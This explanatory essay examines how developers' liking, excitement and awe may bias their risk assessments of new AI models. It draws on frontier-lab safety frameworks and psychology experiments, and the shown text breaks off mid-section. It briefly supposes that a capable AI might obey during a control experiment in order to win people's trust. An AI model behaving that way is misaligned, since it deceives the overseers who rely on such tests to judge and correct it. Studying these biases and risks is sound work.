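# How awe and excitement among developers bias judgments about a new AI system's risk

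## How a developer's feelings can enter a risk judgment

A risk judgment about an AI system is an estimate of how likely the system is to cause harm and how bad the harm would be. For the most capable systems, the company that built the system usually makes the first estimate, then decides whether to release the system, hold it back or add safeguards. Governments and outside testers play some part, but the developers see the system first, know it best and choose most of the tests. Many of them have worked on it for months or years, and they may be proud of it, fond of it or astonished by it. Psychologists have found that such feelings can shift people's estimates of danger. Most of the research deals with consumers, students and inventors, so it is less clear whether these feelings also shift AI developers' estimates, and in which direction.

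### Where judgment comes in

Several large developers have published safety policies built around capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the policy requires new safeguards or a fuller assessment. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, has a "High" and a "Critical" threshold for each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model at the High level needs strong safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level needs them during development too. People have to use their judgment at every stage, from running the tests to acting on the scores, although the process can look mechanical on paper.

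Developers choose the tests used to judge a model's risk. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's Astra model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen those flaws in its training data, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become known more recently, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos 5.1, which accompanied the model's release, explains that the company no longer runs its automated tests of AI research ability because recent models have passed the best human scores on many of them. Both decisions are reasonable, but when a company retires a test, it has to rely more on softer evidence. Companies can also change the thresholds they use to judge risk. Anthropic changed two of its thresholds,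 for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons, in the period covered by its August *Risk Report* (2026).

Testers must also decide how much effort to put into elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do. OpenAI's policy is to test with the highest settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and the best available scaffolds, meaning software that gives the model tools and organizes its work. Even then, OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on the model's abilities. More elicitation can reveal more ability, as it did when Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on designing RNA sequences. Its testers normally allowed two hours of tool use, but the model did better on every measure when they allowed 24 hours and gave it reports of eight earlier attempts by an older model. There is no fixed rule for when to stop,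 so a tester who feels sure that the model is harmless might stop early, while one who feels sure that it is brilliant might keep rewriting the instructions until it succeeds.

The results then need interpreting, and they do not always agree. Anthropic had specialists rate, from 0 to 4, how much Mythos 5.1 helped them in exercises about chemical and biological weapons. Two chemists rated it as equal to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. In a separate exercise, five biologists, each paired with an expert in language models, planned a defense against an engineered crop disease. Two of the teams had a specialist in plant disease and three did not, yet the graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the others, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Anthropic accepted that the generalists had performed nearly as well as the specialists.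 It still concluded that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon, mainly because reviewers found its ideas unoriginal and its plans too optimistic. That conclusion may well be right, but it depends on how much weight originality should get relative to high test scores, which the scores themselves cannot determine.

Finally, somebody has to decide whether the model has crossed the threshold. OpenAI's policy describes this as a matter of "holistic judgment." An internal group of company leaders reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, the company's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Anthropic concluded that its model had not crossed the threshold for automated AI research. It relied partly on trends and internal measures of speed, but most on its staff's experience of working with the model. For novel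 biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic had already called its verdict on the earlier Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models."

Judgment of this sort does not always favor release. On August 7, 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It had come to that view the night before, after a few days of preliminary results and expert opinions. A lenient assessor could have waited for more tests before saying anything. By September 1, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the threshold. The company delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened its protections.

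### The basic terms

Affect is the quick feeling that something is good or bad. People use what psychologists call the affect heuristic when they judge a thing's risks and benefits from that feeling. Awe is a more specific emotion, which people feel before something vast that their present understanding cannot take in. It need not be pleasant, and a person can feel it at a thunderstorm without wanting anything from the storm. Excitement is a pleasant, highly aroused state directed at an expected gain. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, calling Claude Fable 5 "the biggest step up I've felt in our models since Opus 4.5." Cherny was talking about how useful the model was, so his remark is evidence of excitement but not of how he would rate the model's dangers.

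Optimism and overconfidence are properties of judgments, and a calm person can have both. Optimism means expecting better outcomes than the evidence supports. If one in ten comparable models led to serious misuse in its first year, a developer who puts the new model's chance at one in fifty, with no special reason to think it different, is optimistic. Overconfidence means being surer of a judgment than its accuracy warrants, so a pessimist who is far too sure of a disaster is overconfident too. *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts* (Roy-Stang and Davies, 2025) describes the standard demonstration, in which researchers ask people for a range that they are 98% certain contains some quantity, such as the height of the Statue of Liberty. The true figure falls inside such ranges far less often, perhaps 68% of the time.

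### Biased compared with what?

An excited developer who calls a system safe may be correct. Neither excitement nor a stake in the outcome proves the developer wrong. Roy-Stang and Davies borrow a definition of bias as a tendency to form pictures of the world that are "systematically distorted compared to some aspect of objective reality." The distortion has to be systematic, so a single bad judgment is not enough to show bias. There also has to be a benchmark to compare the judgment with.

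One possible benchmark for a risk judgment is whether the system caused harm. This works well for ordinary harms, given enough cases, but hardly at all for catastrophes, because a year without one is about as likely if the annual risk is one in a thousand as if it is one in twenty. Measurement is more practical. If developers say that a model doubles their speed, somebody can time them with and without it. But tests usually measure what a system can do, and estimating whether that ability will lead to harm takes more judgment. The remaining option is to compare the developer's judgment with that of someone who has similar access to the evidence and less reason to want a particular answer. If they disagree, that alone does not show which of them is wrong, since the developer may know something about the system that the outsider missed.

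### Two directions of error

Enthusiasm for an AI system could lower or raise a developer's estimate of its risk. Liking the system may well lower the estimate, because people find it hard to see something they are fond of as a threat. Amazement could raise it, because an astonished developer may credit the system with more ability than it has, and under policies built on capability thresholds, more ability means more danger. A developer can feel both at once, so the net effect could be a higher estimate, a lower one, or no change.

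A made-up example shows what such a shift would do. Suppose every model has a danger score. The scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 among safe models and 2 among dangerous ones, and a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. The developer raises the alarm whenever a score is above 1. That threshold is one standard deviation below the dangerous models' mean, and about 16% of a normal distribution lies below that point, so the developer misses about 16% of dangerous models. The threshold is also one standard deviation above the safe models' mean, so the developer wrongly flags about 16% of safe ones.

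Now suppose that liking makes every score seem 0.5 lower to the developer. The average dangerous model then appears to score 1.5, only half a standard deviation above the line, and the average safe model appears to score −0.5.

| What the developer perceives | Dangerous models missed | Safe models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The true scores | 16% | 16% |
| Every score 0.5 too low (liking) | 31% | 7% |
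| Every score 0.5 too high (amazement) | 7% | 31% |

The fond developer can still tell models apart as well as before, because the two groups remain two standard deviations apart and the ranking of the models is unchanged. But lowering every score by 0.5 has the same effect as leaving the scores alone and raising the alarm threshold from 1 to 1.5. A score at the old threshold was equally likely to come from a dangerous model or a safe one, while a score of 1.5 is about 2.7 times as likely to come from a dangerous one (the ratio at a score of *x* is *e* raised to the power 2*x* − 2). The developer therefore now requires considerably stronger evidence of danger without having decided to. A company that openly adopted the stricter threshold as a policy would have the same error rates, so an outsider who saw only those rates could not tell whether they resulted from fondness or policy.

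A simple count of mistakes would also fail to expose the problem. If 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous, a developer using the true scores makes about 159 mistakes (16 misses and 143 false alarms). With the lowered scores, the total drops to about 91, because most of the models are safe and fewer of them are wrongly flagged. The fond developer looks like the better judge but lets through 31 dangerous models instead of 16. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. For the harms that these policies cover, such as OpenAI's category of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, a miss could be much worse.

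Real assessments are more complicated. Danger is not a single number, a company assesses only a handful of models a year, and nobody knows whether a developer's feelings shift the estimate by 0.5, 0.05 or zero.

### How researchers have applied this to AI

In 2018 Andrew Critch, a researcher on existential risk from AI, drafted a list of biases that could impair judgments about advanced systems. It was left out of a longer research agenda because a prospective co-author feared that AI researchers would know too little cognitive science to follow it, and Critch released it several years later. Critch argues that without a mature method for telling whether people could still stop a system after its release, or whether its aims are compatible with human survival, developers have to rely on intuition, and psychologists have documented how intuition goes wrong. Many findings in that field had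 failed to replicate, so Critch chose effects that had replicated well.

Four of the effects apply most directly to developers. The illusion of control is the tendency to overrate one's own influence over what happens, which would be a serious flaw in anyone judging whether a system can escape control. Escalation of commitment is the tendency to put more into a failing plan because one has already put so much into it. Critch pointed to research that found it in software teams. The mere-exposure effect is the tendency to like something more after repeated contact with it. A review of 208 experiments found this effect robust, and developers are in contact with their systems every day. Optimism, in the form Critch used, is people's belief that they run less risk than their peers. Developers might then think their own system safer than a rival's, or accept that it could hurt some people without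 imagining that it could hurt the developers themselves.

Some of these links require more steps than others. The exposure experiments show that contact with something makes people like it more, but Critch's worry also assumes that liking a system makes people think it safe, which needs its own evidence. Critch also granted that people can overestimate technological risks and lose the benefits as a result, but did not think this was holding AI back, since researchers in the field were well funded and generally hopeful about their work. The list leaves out motivated reasoning, the tendency to reach the conclusion one wants, which is arguably the most obvious source of bias in a company with a product to sell.

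Roy-Stang and Davies consider a much wider range of biases. They started from existing lists in fields such as project management and dropped biases with weak evidence or no clear bearing on AI safety. Their review suggests that developers racing a competitor may be especially prone to the illusion of control, because one study of financial trading linked it to stress and competition. They also describe the "ostrich effect," the avoidance of unwelcome information, and suggest that developers might overlook signs that a project is less safe than they had hoped. They are more guarded than Critch about optimism, noting that it can exist alongside pessimism and that both vary so much from person to person that general conclusions may not be possible.

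The argument in both works is that AI developers, being human, probably show effects that psychologists have found in the general population or in some other occupation. Neither work includes any data on developers. Extending findings in this way is sensible for generating hypotheses, but it can't show how strong an effect is in people who have technical training, test results and colleagues who may disagree. Roy-Stang and Davies sketch an experiment that would help with one of the biases. People would play an online game alongside an AI that obeys their instructions 100%, 90% or 80% of the time, and would then rate how much control they had on a scale from 0 to 10. The experimenters would set the true level of obedience, so they could compare the ratings with a benchmark that real assessments often lack. The two researchers admit, however, that a sufficiently capable AI might obey during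 the game to win the players' trust.

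## How liking a technology lowers its judged risk

Most of the evidence that people judge a thing safer when they like it comes from research on the affect heuristic, which grew out of a puzzle about ordinary hazards. When people rate long lists of technologies and activities, they tend to rate the riskier ones as less useful. *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) reports that people see smoking and food additives as very risky and of little benefit, and vaccines, antibiotics and X-rays as the reverse. This is puzzling because a large benefit does not make a risk small. If anything, the researchers expected real risks and benefits to rise together, because society tends to ban dangerous things that do little good but tolerates some that are very useful.

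### One feeling, two answers

The affect heuristic offers an explanation. Suppose somebody asks you how risky nuclear power is. The words call up images, perhaps of Chernobyl or of clean electricity, that your past experience has tied to good or bad feelings. Slovic, Peters and colleagues, in *Affect, Risk, and Decision Making*, call this feeling a "faint whisper of emotion." You have it before you weigh any evidence, and because working out the actual risk would be hard, you use it as a guide. If the feeling is bad, you say the risk is high. When somebody then asks how useful nuclear power is, you consult the same feeling and say it is not very useful. The two answers are inversely related because both came from that feeling, not because you inferred one from the other.

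This shortcut often works well, since people usually have good reason for their bad feelings about dangerous things. Slovic and colleagues argue that nobody could act rationally without such feelings. The shortcut fails when a feeling comes from something unrelated to danger, such as a product's elegance or usefulness.

In 1994 the psychologists Ali Alhakami and Paul Slovic tested whether feelings could explain why people who see more risk in something tend to see less benefit in it. They had Americans rate hazards such as pesticides for risk and benefit, and also on scales from good to bad and from nice to awful. People who liked an activity tended to rate its risks low and its benefits high, and people who disliked it did the opposite. *The inverse relation between risks and benefits* (Sleboda and Lagerkvist, 2021) reports that the gap between the two ratings was wide among people with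 strong feelings in either direction and narrower among those who felt neutral. These results are consistent with feelings shaping both ratings. But Alhakami and Slovic measured feelings without changing them, so people may have liked the things they had already judged to be safe and useful.

### Two experiments

Finucane and colleagues tried to make people rely more on their feelings by hurrying them. They asked 54 first-year psychology students in Western Australia to rate the risk and benefit to Australian society of 23 items, including cars, chemical plants and cellular phones. About half of the students had 5.2 seconds for each rating, and the others had no time limit. Hurrying leaves less time for analysis, so if the inverse relation between judged risk and judged benefit comes from feelings, it should be stronger in the hurried group.

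It was stronger, but how much stronger depends on the measure. In the table, a correlation of −1 means a perfect inverse relation and 0 means no relation.

| What the correlation compares | Hurried | Unhurried |
|---|---|---|
| The group's average ratings, across all 23 items | −0.80 | −0.75 |
| One student's own ratings, across 21 items (average student) | −0.45 | −0.33 |
| Different students' ratings of the same item (average item) | −0.37 | −0.12 |

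The bottom row is closest to the case of several developers who differ in how much they like the same system. Without time pressure, students who thought an item more useful hardly thought it any safer. For alcoholic drinks, the correlation between judged usefulness and judged risk was 0.07 without time pressure and −0.71 with it, while for nuclear power it was −0.07 and −0.30. Slovic and colleagues later wrote that the inverse relation "increased greatly" under time pressure. That is fair for the bottom row, but the top row barely changed, and the difference in the middle row was borderline statistically significant. The unhurried students also took only about a second longer per rating than the hurried ones (about 5.5 seconds versus 4.4), so neither group can have done much analysis.

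The second experiment tried to change the feeling itself. Finucane and colleagues had just over 200 students at the University of Oregon rate nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives for risk and benefit on ten-point scales. The students then read a short passage about each technology and rated all three again. The researchers randomly assigned each student to read passages that stressed high risk, low risk, high benefit or low benefit, without discussing the other attribute. The high-benefit passage on nuclear power, for example, described an almost unlimited supply of electricity that did not depend on imported oil, and did not mention accidents or waste. If students judged risk only from information about risk, this passage should not have changed their risk ratings.

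Risk and benefit ratings generally moved in opposite directions, as the affect heuristic predicts. Students who read that nuclear power had a good safety record lowered their average risk rating from 7.48 to 6.61 and also raised their average benefit rating from 5.25 to 6.02. Across the 12 combinations of passage and technology, shifts in the attribute the passage discussed had a correlation of −0.75 with shifts in the attribute it left out. The two exceptions to the general pattern were the low-benefit passages on nuclear power and food preservatives.

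Individual students were less predictable than these averages suggest. In only 331 of 657 attempts, about half, did the passage move the targeted rating in the intended direction. In those 331 cases, the other rating moved as predicted 45% of the time, didn't change 31% of the time, and moved in the opposite direction 23% of the time. Good news about a technology's benefits therefore makes a lower risk rating more likely, but many people don't react that way.

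### The replication

In *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022) repeated the second experiment with the original passages and a much larger sample. They analyzed answers from 1,552 adults, half in the United States and half in the United Kingdom, with an average age of 39. They registered their plans in advance and used a statistical model that accounted for each person rating three technologies. The main result held up. Across the 12 combinations, the correlation was −0.87 in the American sample and −0.84 in the British one. The next table gives the average change in the rating that the passage did not discuss.

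| What the passage stressed | Rating it did not discuss | Predicted change | Actual change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | Benefit | Fall | −1.01 |
| Low risk | Benefit | Rise | +0.74 |
| High benefit | Risk | Fall | −0.62 |
| Low benefit | Risk | Rise | −0.14 |

People who read that the technologies had low benefits lowered their benefit ratings considerably, but they did not rate the technologies as riskier. Efendic and colleagues suggest that news of a small benefit may not make people feel much. Alternatively, people may sense that useless things are seldom very dangerous, because nobody would tolerate them if they were.

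The high-benefit row matters most for developers, because a developer who watches a model do something impressive has just received good news about its benefits. Judged risk fell by 0.62 points in that row, but the passage may not have caused the whole drop. Neither experiment included a group that rated everything twice without reading anything in between, so it is unclear how far ratings drift on their own. Risk ratings also fell by 0.14 points among people who read about low benefits. The difference between the high-benefit and low-benefit groups, about half a point, is therefore a safer estimate. The equivalent difference for the effect of risk information on judged benefit is about 1.75 points, so the effect that would make an impressed developer too relaxed about risk is much the weaker of the two.

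The replication also covered incidental mood, meaning feelings unrelated to the thing being judged. The American participants rated how pleasant and how activated they felt. The inverse relation was somewhat stronger among those who felt more pleasant, while activation made no clear difference. Efendic and colleagues think that people in a good mood may rely more on quick impressions. The finding is tentative because the 95% confidence interval for the effect of pleasantness (−0.16 to −0.01) only just excluded zero, few participants felt bad, and the researchers measured moods without trying to change them. In 2014, Daniel Västfjäll and colleagues had found that a bad mood strengthened the inverse relation, so the role of mood remains unsettled, and particular emotions such as awe may have separate effects.

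### Are feelings really the cause?

Neither team measured how people felt about the three technologies before and after reading. Efendic and colleagues acknowledge that their results fit the affect heuristic but do not show that feelings connect the two ratings. Several other mechanisms would produce a similar pattern.

The relation appears within individuals' ratings as well as in group averages, though averaging exaggerates it. Averaging cancels out individual quirks, so a group's average ratings can correlate strongly even when few of its members' ratings do. If averaging alone produced the relation, the correlations within each person's ratings would be close to zero. Skagerlund, Forsblad and colleagues (2020), in *The Affect Heuristic and Risk Perception*, had young Swedish adults rate 64 everyday activities. The correlation was −0.85 for the group's averages and −0.50 for the average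 individual. In the Australian experiment, 49 of the 54 students had a negative correlation.

Activities judged riskier tend to be judged less useful even when different people rate risk and benefit. Skagerlund and colleagues had one group of about 200 people rate only the risks of the 64 activities and another group of about 200 rate only the benefits. The correlation between the two groups' averages was −0.86, almost the same as in the group that rated both. A wish to look consistent cannot explain this result, because nobody in these two groups gave both ratings. It could still have affected the experiments with passages, where everybody rated both risk and benefit twice, since somebody who has just called pesticides very risky may feel awkward about calling them very useful.

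But a correlation across a list of activities may not show bias, because riskier activities may really have fewer benefits. When Skagerlund and colleagues gave almost the same list to a group of students, taking ecstasy, smoking and shoplifting received some of the highest risk ratings and lowest benefit ratings, while reading and drinking water received the opposite. None of these ratings is obviously a mistake. Finucane and colleagues hypothesized that real risks and benefits rise together, but this need not hold for a list that includes both shoplifting and eating a salad. The experiments with passages are much better evidence, because they changed what people knew about a technology without changing the technology itself.

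People who are asked to rate a technology's risk may be subtracting its benefits from their answer, and this possibility is hard to rule out. In *Perceived Risk, Dread, and Benefits*, Gregory and Mendelsohn (1993) reanalyzed the average ratings that 175 people had given to 84 technologies, products and activities. Risk ratings were higher for things that people expected to cause more deaths. But when expected deaths and several other characteristics were equal, ratings were lower for things that brought pleasure or economic gains, and the effect of pleasure was especially strong for technologies. Gregory and Mendelsohn concluded that these are "net" ratings, with the benefits already subtracted. If so, someone who reads about the advantages of nuclear power and then gives it a lower risk rating may not have changed their mind about the chance of an accident.

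Net ratings, in which people subtract benefits from risks, would explain the experiments with passages about as well as the affect heuristic does. Both accounts predict the three results that came out as expected, and both wrongly predict that low benefits raise judged risk. Finucane and colleagues used the time-pressure experiment to distinguish them. Subtraction takes thought, so hurrying people should make net ratings less common and weaken the inverse relation between judged risk and benefit, but the relation grew stronger. That is some evidence against deliberate subtraction. It does not rule out the simpler possibility, raised by Efendic and colleagues, that people take "risky" to mean "bad" and "beneficial" to mean "good."

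A more specific question, such as how many people a technology will kill next year, would help separate the two explanations. After reading about the technology's benefits, people who had only been giving net ratings would not change their answer, while people whose feelings had distorted their estimate of the danger would give a lower number. Sokolowska and Sleboda (2015), in *The Inverse Relation Between Risks and Benefits*, came close to this comparison in four studies of hazards ranging from investments to stem cell research. Feelings guided people's general judgments of risk and benefit but not their specific ones, which suggests that at least part of the effect depends on how vague the word "risk" is.

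Finally, people may be making a reasonable inference. The high-benefit passage mentioned that nuclear power already supplied a substantial share of American electricity, and a reader could infer that an industry of that size must be reasonably safe. The low-risk passage mentioned that federal regulators work at every plant, and a reader could infer that the government thinks nuclear power is worth the trouble. These inferences would logically connect each passage to the rating of the quality it didn't discuss, though Slovic and colleagues saw no apparent connection. If people do reason this way, the inverse relation between judged risk and benefit should be stronger among those who think harder.

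The time-pressure experiment counts against that point, but a survey of 3,228 Swedes by Sleboda and Lagerkvist supports it. Participants judged the harms and benefits of five technologies, including vaccines and pesticides, and filled in a questionnaire about how much they enjoy thinking. Contrary to what the researchers had expected, people who saw more benefit to humans saw less harm if they were among those who enjoyed thinking most (correlations from −0.39 to −0.60), but more harm if they were among those who enjoyed it least (0.34 to 0.44).

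Careless answers might explain the positive correlations. The people who least enjoyed thinking gave average ratings of about 7 out of 11 for both harm and benefit to humans, whatever the technology. Most of the questionnaire's 30 statements were also reverse-scored, so anybody who marked 4 out of 5 for every statement would have landed in this group. The negative correlations among people who enjoyed thinking are harder to dismiss. These people may have inferred a technology's harm from its benefit, or the reverse, or they may have used their reasoning to defend an opinion they already held. Skagerlund and colleagues found a weaker inverse relation between risk and benefit among people who were better at resisting tempting wrong answers, but they tested only 41 students.

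On balance, it is well established that people rate a technology as slightly less risky after learning about its benefits. It is less clear that feelings cause this, or that people who rate the risk lower would also estimate a lower chance of an accident.

### Does expertise protect people?

Sokolowska and Sleboda also compared experts with laypeople. Technical expertise helped people avoid treating a hazard as all good or all bad, but only when scientists understood its consequences well. For new and poorly understood hazards, such as stem cell research, experts' judgments also showed the inverse relation between risk and benefit. A new AI model is surely one of these hazards, because it has no accident record and its makers are still finding out what it can do. Other research on expertise has given conflicting results, and Sleboda and Lagerkvist regard the question as open.

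Vivid images can affect professionals' judgments even in their own field. Slovic and colleagues describe a study in which experienced forensic psychologists and psychiatrists considered whether to discharge a mental patient. Some read that 20 of every 100 similar patients would commit an act of violence, and 41% of them refused to discharge the patient. Others read the same risk stated as a 20% chance, and only 21% refused. Follow-up studies found that people who read "20 of every 100" formed frightening images of violent patients, while those who read a percentage pictured a single person who was unlikely to hurt anybody. This is evidence that feelings can influence experts' risk judgments, although it concerns fear of a patient rather than fondness for a technology.

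### A developer who has just seen a model do something useful

Suppose a new model takes an hour to fix a fault that a team has struggled with for a week. That afternoon, a colleague asks a delighted developer how dangerous the model is overall. Liking the model should lower the developer's risk estimate most for a question like this, which is general, concerns something new and has no agreed answer. The effect should be much weaker for a specific question, such as whether the model completed a simulated attack. A company that builds its assessment from many specific questions may still be exposed to the effect when somebody combines the answers into one verdict.

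Participants in these experiments had read a paragraph and had no data, whereas developers can spend weeks on an assessment, run more tests and argue with colleagues, though OpenAI's first announcement about Astra showed that they do not always have that long. There is also no way to convert half a point on a ten-point scale into a change in the estimated probability of a disaster. Because participants gave their second ratings soon after reading, the experiments cannot show whether the effect fades by the next morning or builds up over months of working with a system that keeps being useful.

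For AI, a benefit can be evidence about the risk. Finucane and colleagues tried to describe benefits that had no bearing on danger, but an AI model's usefulness and its danger often come from the same ability. A model that is good at finding flaws in software helps engineers repair them and criminals exploit them. A developer who watches it find a flaw should therefore raise their estimate of its risk, but liking the model more would tend to lower that estimate. Many developers know this, so they may correct for the feeling or even overcorrect.

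A company could test this on its own staff. Before asking assessors to estimate a model's cyber risk, it could show half of them something delightful but largely unrelated to hacking, such as music the model had written. If that half gave lower estimates than the rest, the most likely reason would be their greater liking for the model.

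## What awe and excitement do to judgment

The affect heuristic classifies feelings only as good or bad. Awe and excitement both usually feel good, so it predicts that either one will make a developer see less danger in a new model. Some psychologists find this too crude. They think an emotion also includes a view of the situation that caused it, such as how certain the outcome is, and that this view affects whatever the person judges next. If they are right, awe and excitement could affect judgment differently even when they are equally pleasant.

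### Certainty and control

Lerner and Keltner (2001), in *Fear, Anger, and Risk*, found that fearful people gave pessimistic estimates of risk, while angry people gave optimistic ones, closer to those of happy people than to those of fearful people. Fear and anger both feel bad, so unpleasantness alone can't explain the difference. Lerner and Keltner's account predicts it from how people see their situation. Frightened people are typically unsure what will happen and feel that they can't control it, while angry people tend to feel sure of what happened and to think that somebody was in control. Psychologists call such views appraisals, and in this account people carry them over into their next judgment, even when the subject is unrelated.

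It isn't obvious what the account predicts for excitement. The table shows where four other emotions belong.

| | Certain and in control | Uncertain and not in control |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasant | Happiness | Hope |
| Unpleasant | Anger | Fear |

Excitement about a gain that hasn't arrived yet resembles both happiness and hope. It should make people more optimistic if it works like happiness, but if it works like hope, the account predicts it will make them more pessimistic about uncertain events, as fear does.

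In *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments*, Lu, Efendic and Feldman (2025) repeated three of the four original experiments and tested the prediction about hope. Reviewers approved the plan before data collection began. The researchers asked 780 American online workers how angry, fearful, happy and hopeful they generally were. The workers then compared their own chances of experiencing 23 events, such as developing cancer or doubling their income, with those of other workers of the same age and sex.

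With fear and happiness held constant, angrier people were more optimistic, as Lerner and Keltner had found. Without that adjustment, anger had a correlation of −0.15 with optimism, because angry people also tended to be more fearful and less happy. Hope, unlike fear, was positively correlated with optimism (0.48), about as strongly as happiness was (0.46).

The Appraisal-Tendency Framework did worst at predicting judgments about bad events, which are the closest to harm from an AI system. When Lu and colleagues looked only at events such as cancer, car accidents and lawsuits, angry and fearful people were pessimistic and happy people were optimistic. Whether a feeling is good or bad explains that pattern better than certainty and control do. Chambers (2024), who handled the peer review, titled the decision *Mixed evidence for the Appraisal-Tendency Framework*.

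If excitement resembles either happiness or hope, it probably goes with optimism. But Lu and colleagues measured lasting temperaments, and happy people may be optimistic because they really do face fewer misfortunes. They left out the original experiment that induced emotions, which would have been better evidence of cause and effect. Matsumoto and Wilson (2022) induced emotions in 307 students and measured their inclination to take risks. Students in a neutral state scored lowest, and emotion in general raised the scores. Being worked up may therefore matter as well as the particular emotion, though being willing to take a risk is different from judging how large it is.

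### Excited skiers

Skiers call the euphoria of riding fresh snow, or looking forward to it, "powder fever." *Powder Fever and Its Impact on Decision-Making in Avalanche Terrain* (Mannberg, Hendrikx and colleagues, 2021) tested whether it makes people underrate avalanche danger. In the first study, 44 people in Norway watched a 15-minute film. One group saw skiers riding steep slopes in good snow, and the other saw skiers in an avalanche accident. Everyone then looked at pictures of 15 runs and rated how risky each would be for them. The films clearly changed how people felt, but the two groups gave almost the same average risk rating. They also noticed about the same number of signs of avalanche danger in another set of photographs.

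A second study, with 139 people at avalanche safety seminars, again found no difference between the groups in judged risk. Both groups became less willing to take risks after their film, perhaps because the seminar had made them cautious.

Comparing a thrilling film with a frightening one should exaggerate any effect, which makes these results more convincing. But the samples may have been too small to detect a modest effect, and Mannberg and colleagues did not assign people to films at random. In the first study, participants chose an evening without knowing which film they would see, and the group that saw the accident turned out to include keener thrill-seekers. If thrill-seekers think slopes are safer, this difference could have hidden some of the film's effect.

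In the third study, 192 skiers in Montana filled in a questionnaire at the foot of a lift that serves extreme terrain, and 61 people answered the same questions later at home. Respondents were happier and more excited at the lift, but on six of seven questions about risky behavior, they were no more willing to take the risk there than at home. The exception was skiing with a partner whose skills they did not know.

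Mannberg and colleagues also cite earlier research in which backcountry skiers judged the slopes they liked to be less risky. This is consistent with their own results if a feeling's effect on judgment depends on what the feeling is about. A film of strangers skiing leaves viewers excited in general, whereas skiers who like a slope have a feeling about the thing they are judging. A developer's excitement is usually about the model under assessment, so it is closer to liking the slope. The ski films are better evidence about a developer who arrives at a safety review excited about something else, such as a pay raise.

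### Awe and the need to understand

The psychologists Dacher Keltner and Jonathan Haidt proposed in 2003 that awe requires both vastness and a failure to understand. The vastness can be of size, as with a canyon, or of power or ability, as with a great work of art. The failure to understand creates what Keltner and Haidt called a need for accommodation, which means the person has to revise what they thought they knew. A mountain that someone sees every day is vast but no longer requires revision, and a card trick can be baffling without seeming vast. An engineer who believed that language models could only imitate text might feel awe when one of them proved a new theorem.

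Revising one's understanding takes effort and may fail. An awed person might therefore study the evidence more carefully or seize on an explanation that relieves the discomfort. Experiments support each possibility.

Griskevicius, Shiota and Neufeld (2010), in *Influence of Different Positive Emotions on Persuasion Processing*, compared awe and excitement directly. They had 398 students write about a personal memory. The excitement group wrote about a time when they were looking forward to something good, the awe group about seeing a panoramic view for the first time, and a neutral group about doing laundry. The students then read nine arguments for a new compulsory exam, either strong ones, with figures on graduates' salaries, or weak ones, such as a poll that a professor's son had taken of his friends.

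The emotions did not change how students responded to the strong arguments. The weak arguments persuaded excited students somewhat more than the neutral group (*p* = 0.055, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance) and persuaded awed students less (*p* = 0.034). The awed students seem to have noticed that the arguments were weak. In a second experiment, 337 students read a weak essay for harsher grading, supposedly by a Harvard professor. Students who had imagined sitting down to a favorite meal were again more persuaded than the neutral group (*p* = 0.042). Those who had imagined the view from the Eiffel Tower were relatively unimpressed.

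Excited students also tended to have more favorable thoughts about the essay, which may explain why it persuaded them. A similar bias in an AI company could lead an excited assessor to accept a weak argument that a model is safe or a weak argument that it is dangerous, depending on which arguments were circulating. The effects were small, though. Each emotion accounted for only about 1% of the variation in the first experiment, and several results were close to the threshold for statistical significance. Parmley, Zhang and colleagues (2020) offer some support in a conference poster, *Persuasion Processing*. They found that weak arguments persuaded people who felt serene more than people who felt awe.

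Other research suggests that awe makes people less careful. In five studies, Valdesolo and Graham (2014), in *Awe, Uncertainty, and Agency Detection*, found that awe made people more likely to see intention behind events. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Experiencing Awe Increases Belief in the Supernatural*, participants in some of the studies watched either scenes from the nature series *Planet Earth* or a news interview. Those who saw the nature scenes believed more strongly that events follow the plan of a god or some other nonhuman being. In another experiment, participants who saw the nature scenes were more likely to think that a person had designed a random string of numbers. Valdesolo and Graham traced both effects to discomfort with uncertainty, which awe increased. They repeated their main effects within the five studies, but replication by another team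 would be stronger evidence.

The two sets of results may be compatible. Griskevicius and colleagues also found that people felt less certain in a situation that inspired awe. Their students could relieve the uncertainty by examining the arguments in front of them. People looking at random numbers had nothing to examine, so they may have relieved it by assuming that someone had designed the numbers. If this is right, awe should bias a safety review less when there are plenty of test results than when the assessors have to guess why a model behaved as it did.

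Jonathon McPhetres reported in 2019 that awe also made people more aware of gaps in their own knowledge. This could reduce overconfidence, since a developer who realizes how little anybody understands about a model may be slower to declare it safe. But Valdesolo and Graham's results suggest that people who notice a gap may also want to close it quickly.

Developers may also get used to awe. Valdesolo and Graham found that a moment of awe makes people less tolerant of uncertainty, but Griskevicius and colleagues cite research in which people prone to awe had less need for quick, definite answers. A developer who has been astonished by a new model every few months for years may react differently from a student watching a nature film.

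### Pleasant and threatening awe

Awe can also be frightening, as when someone watches a tsunami. Sawada and Nomura (2020), in *Influence of Positive and Threatened Awe on the Attitude Toward Norm Violations*, showed 48 students in Kyoto a dull film about a car factory and then a two-minute film of either beautiful landscapes or tsunamis and floods. Both nature films produced awe and made the students feel smaller. After each film, the students rated how inappropriate various actions were, such as cycling on a highway.

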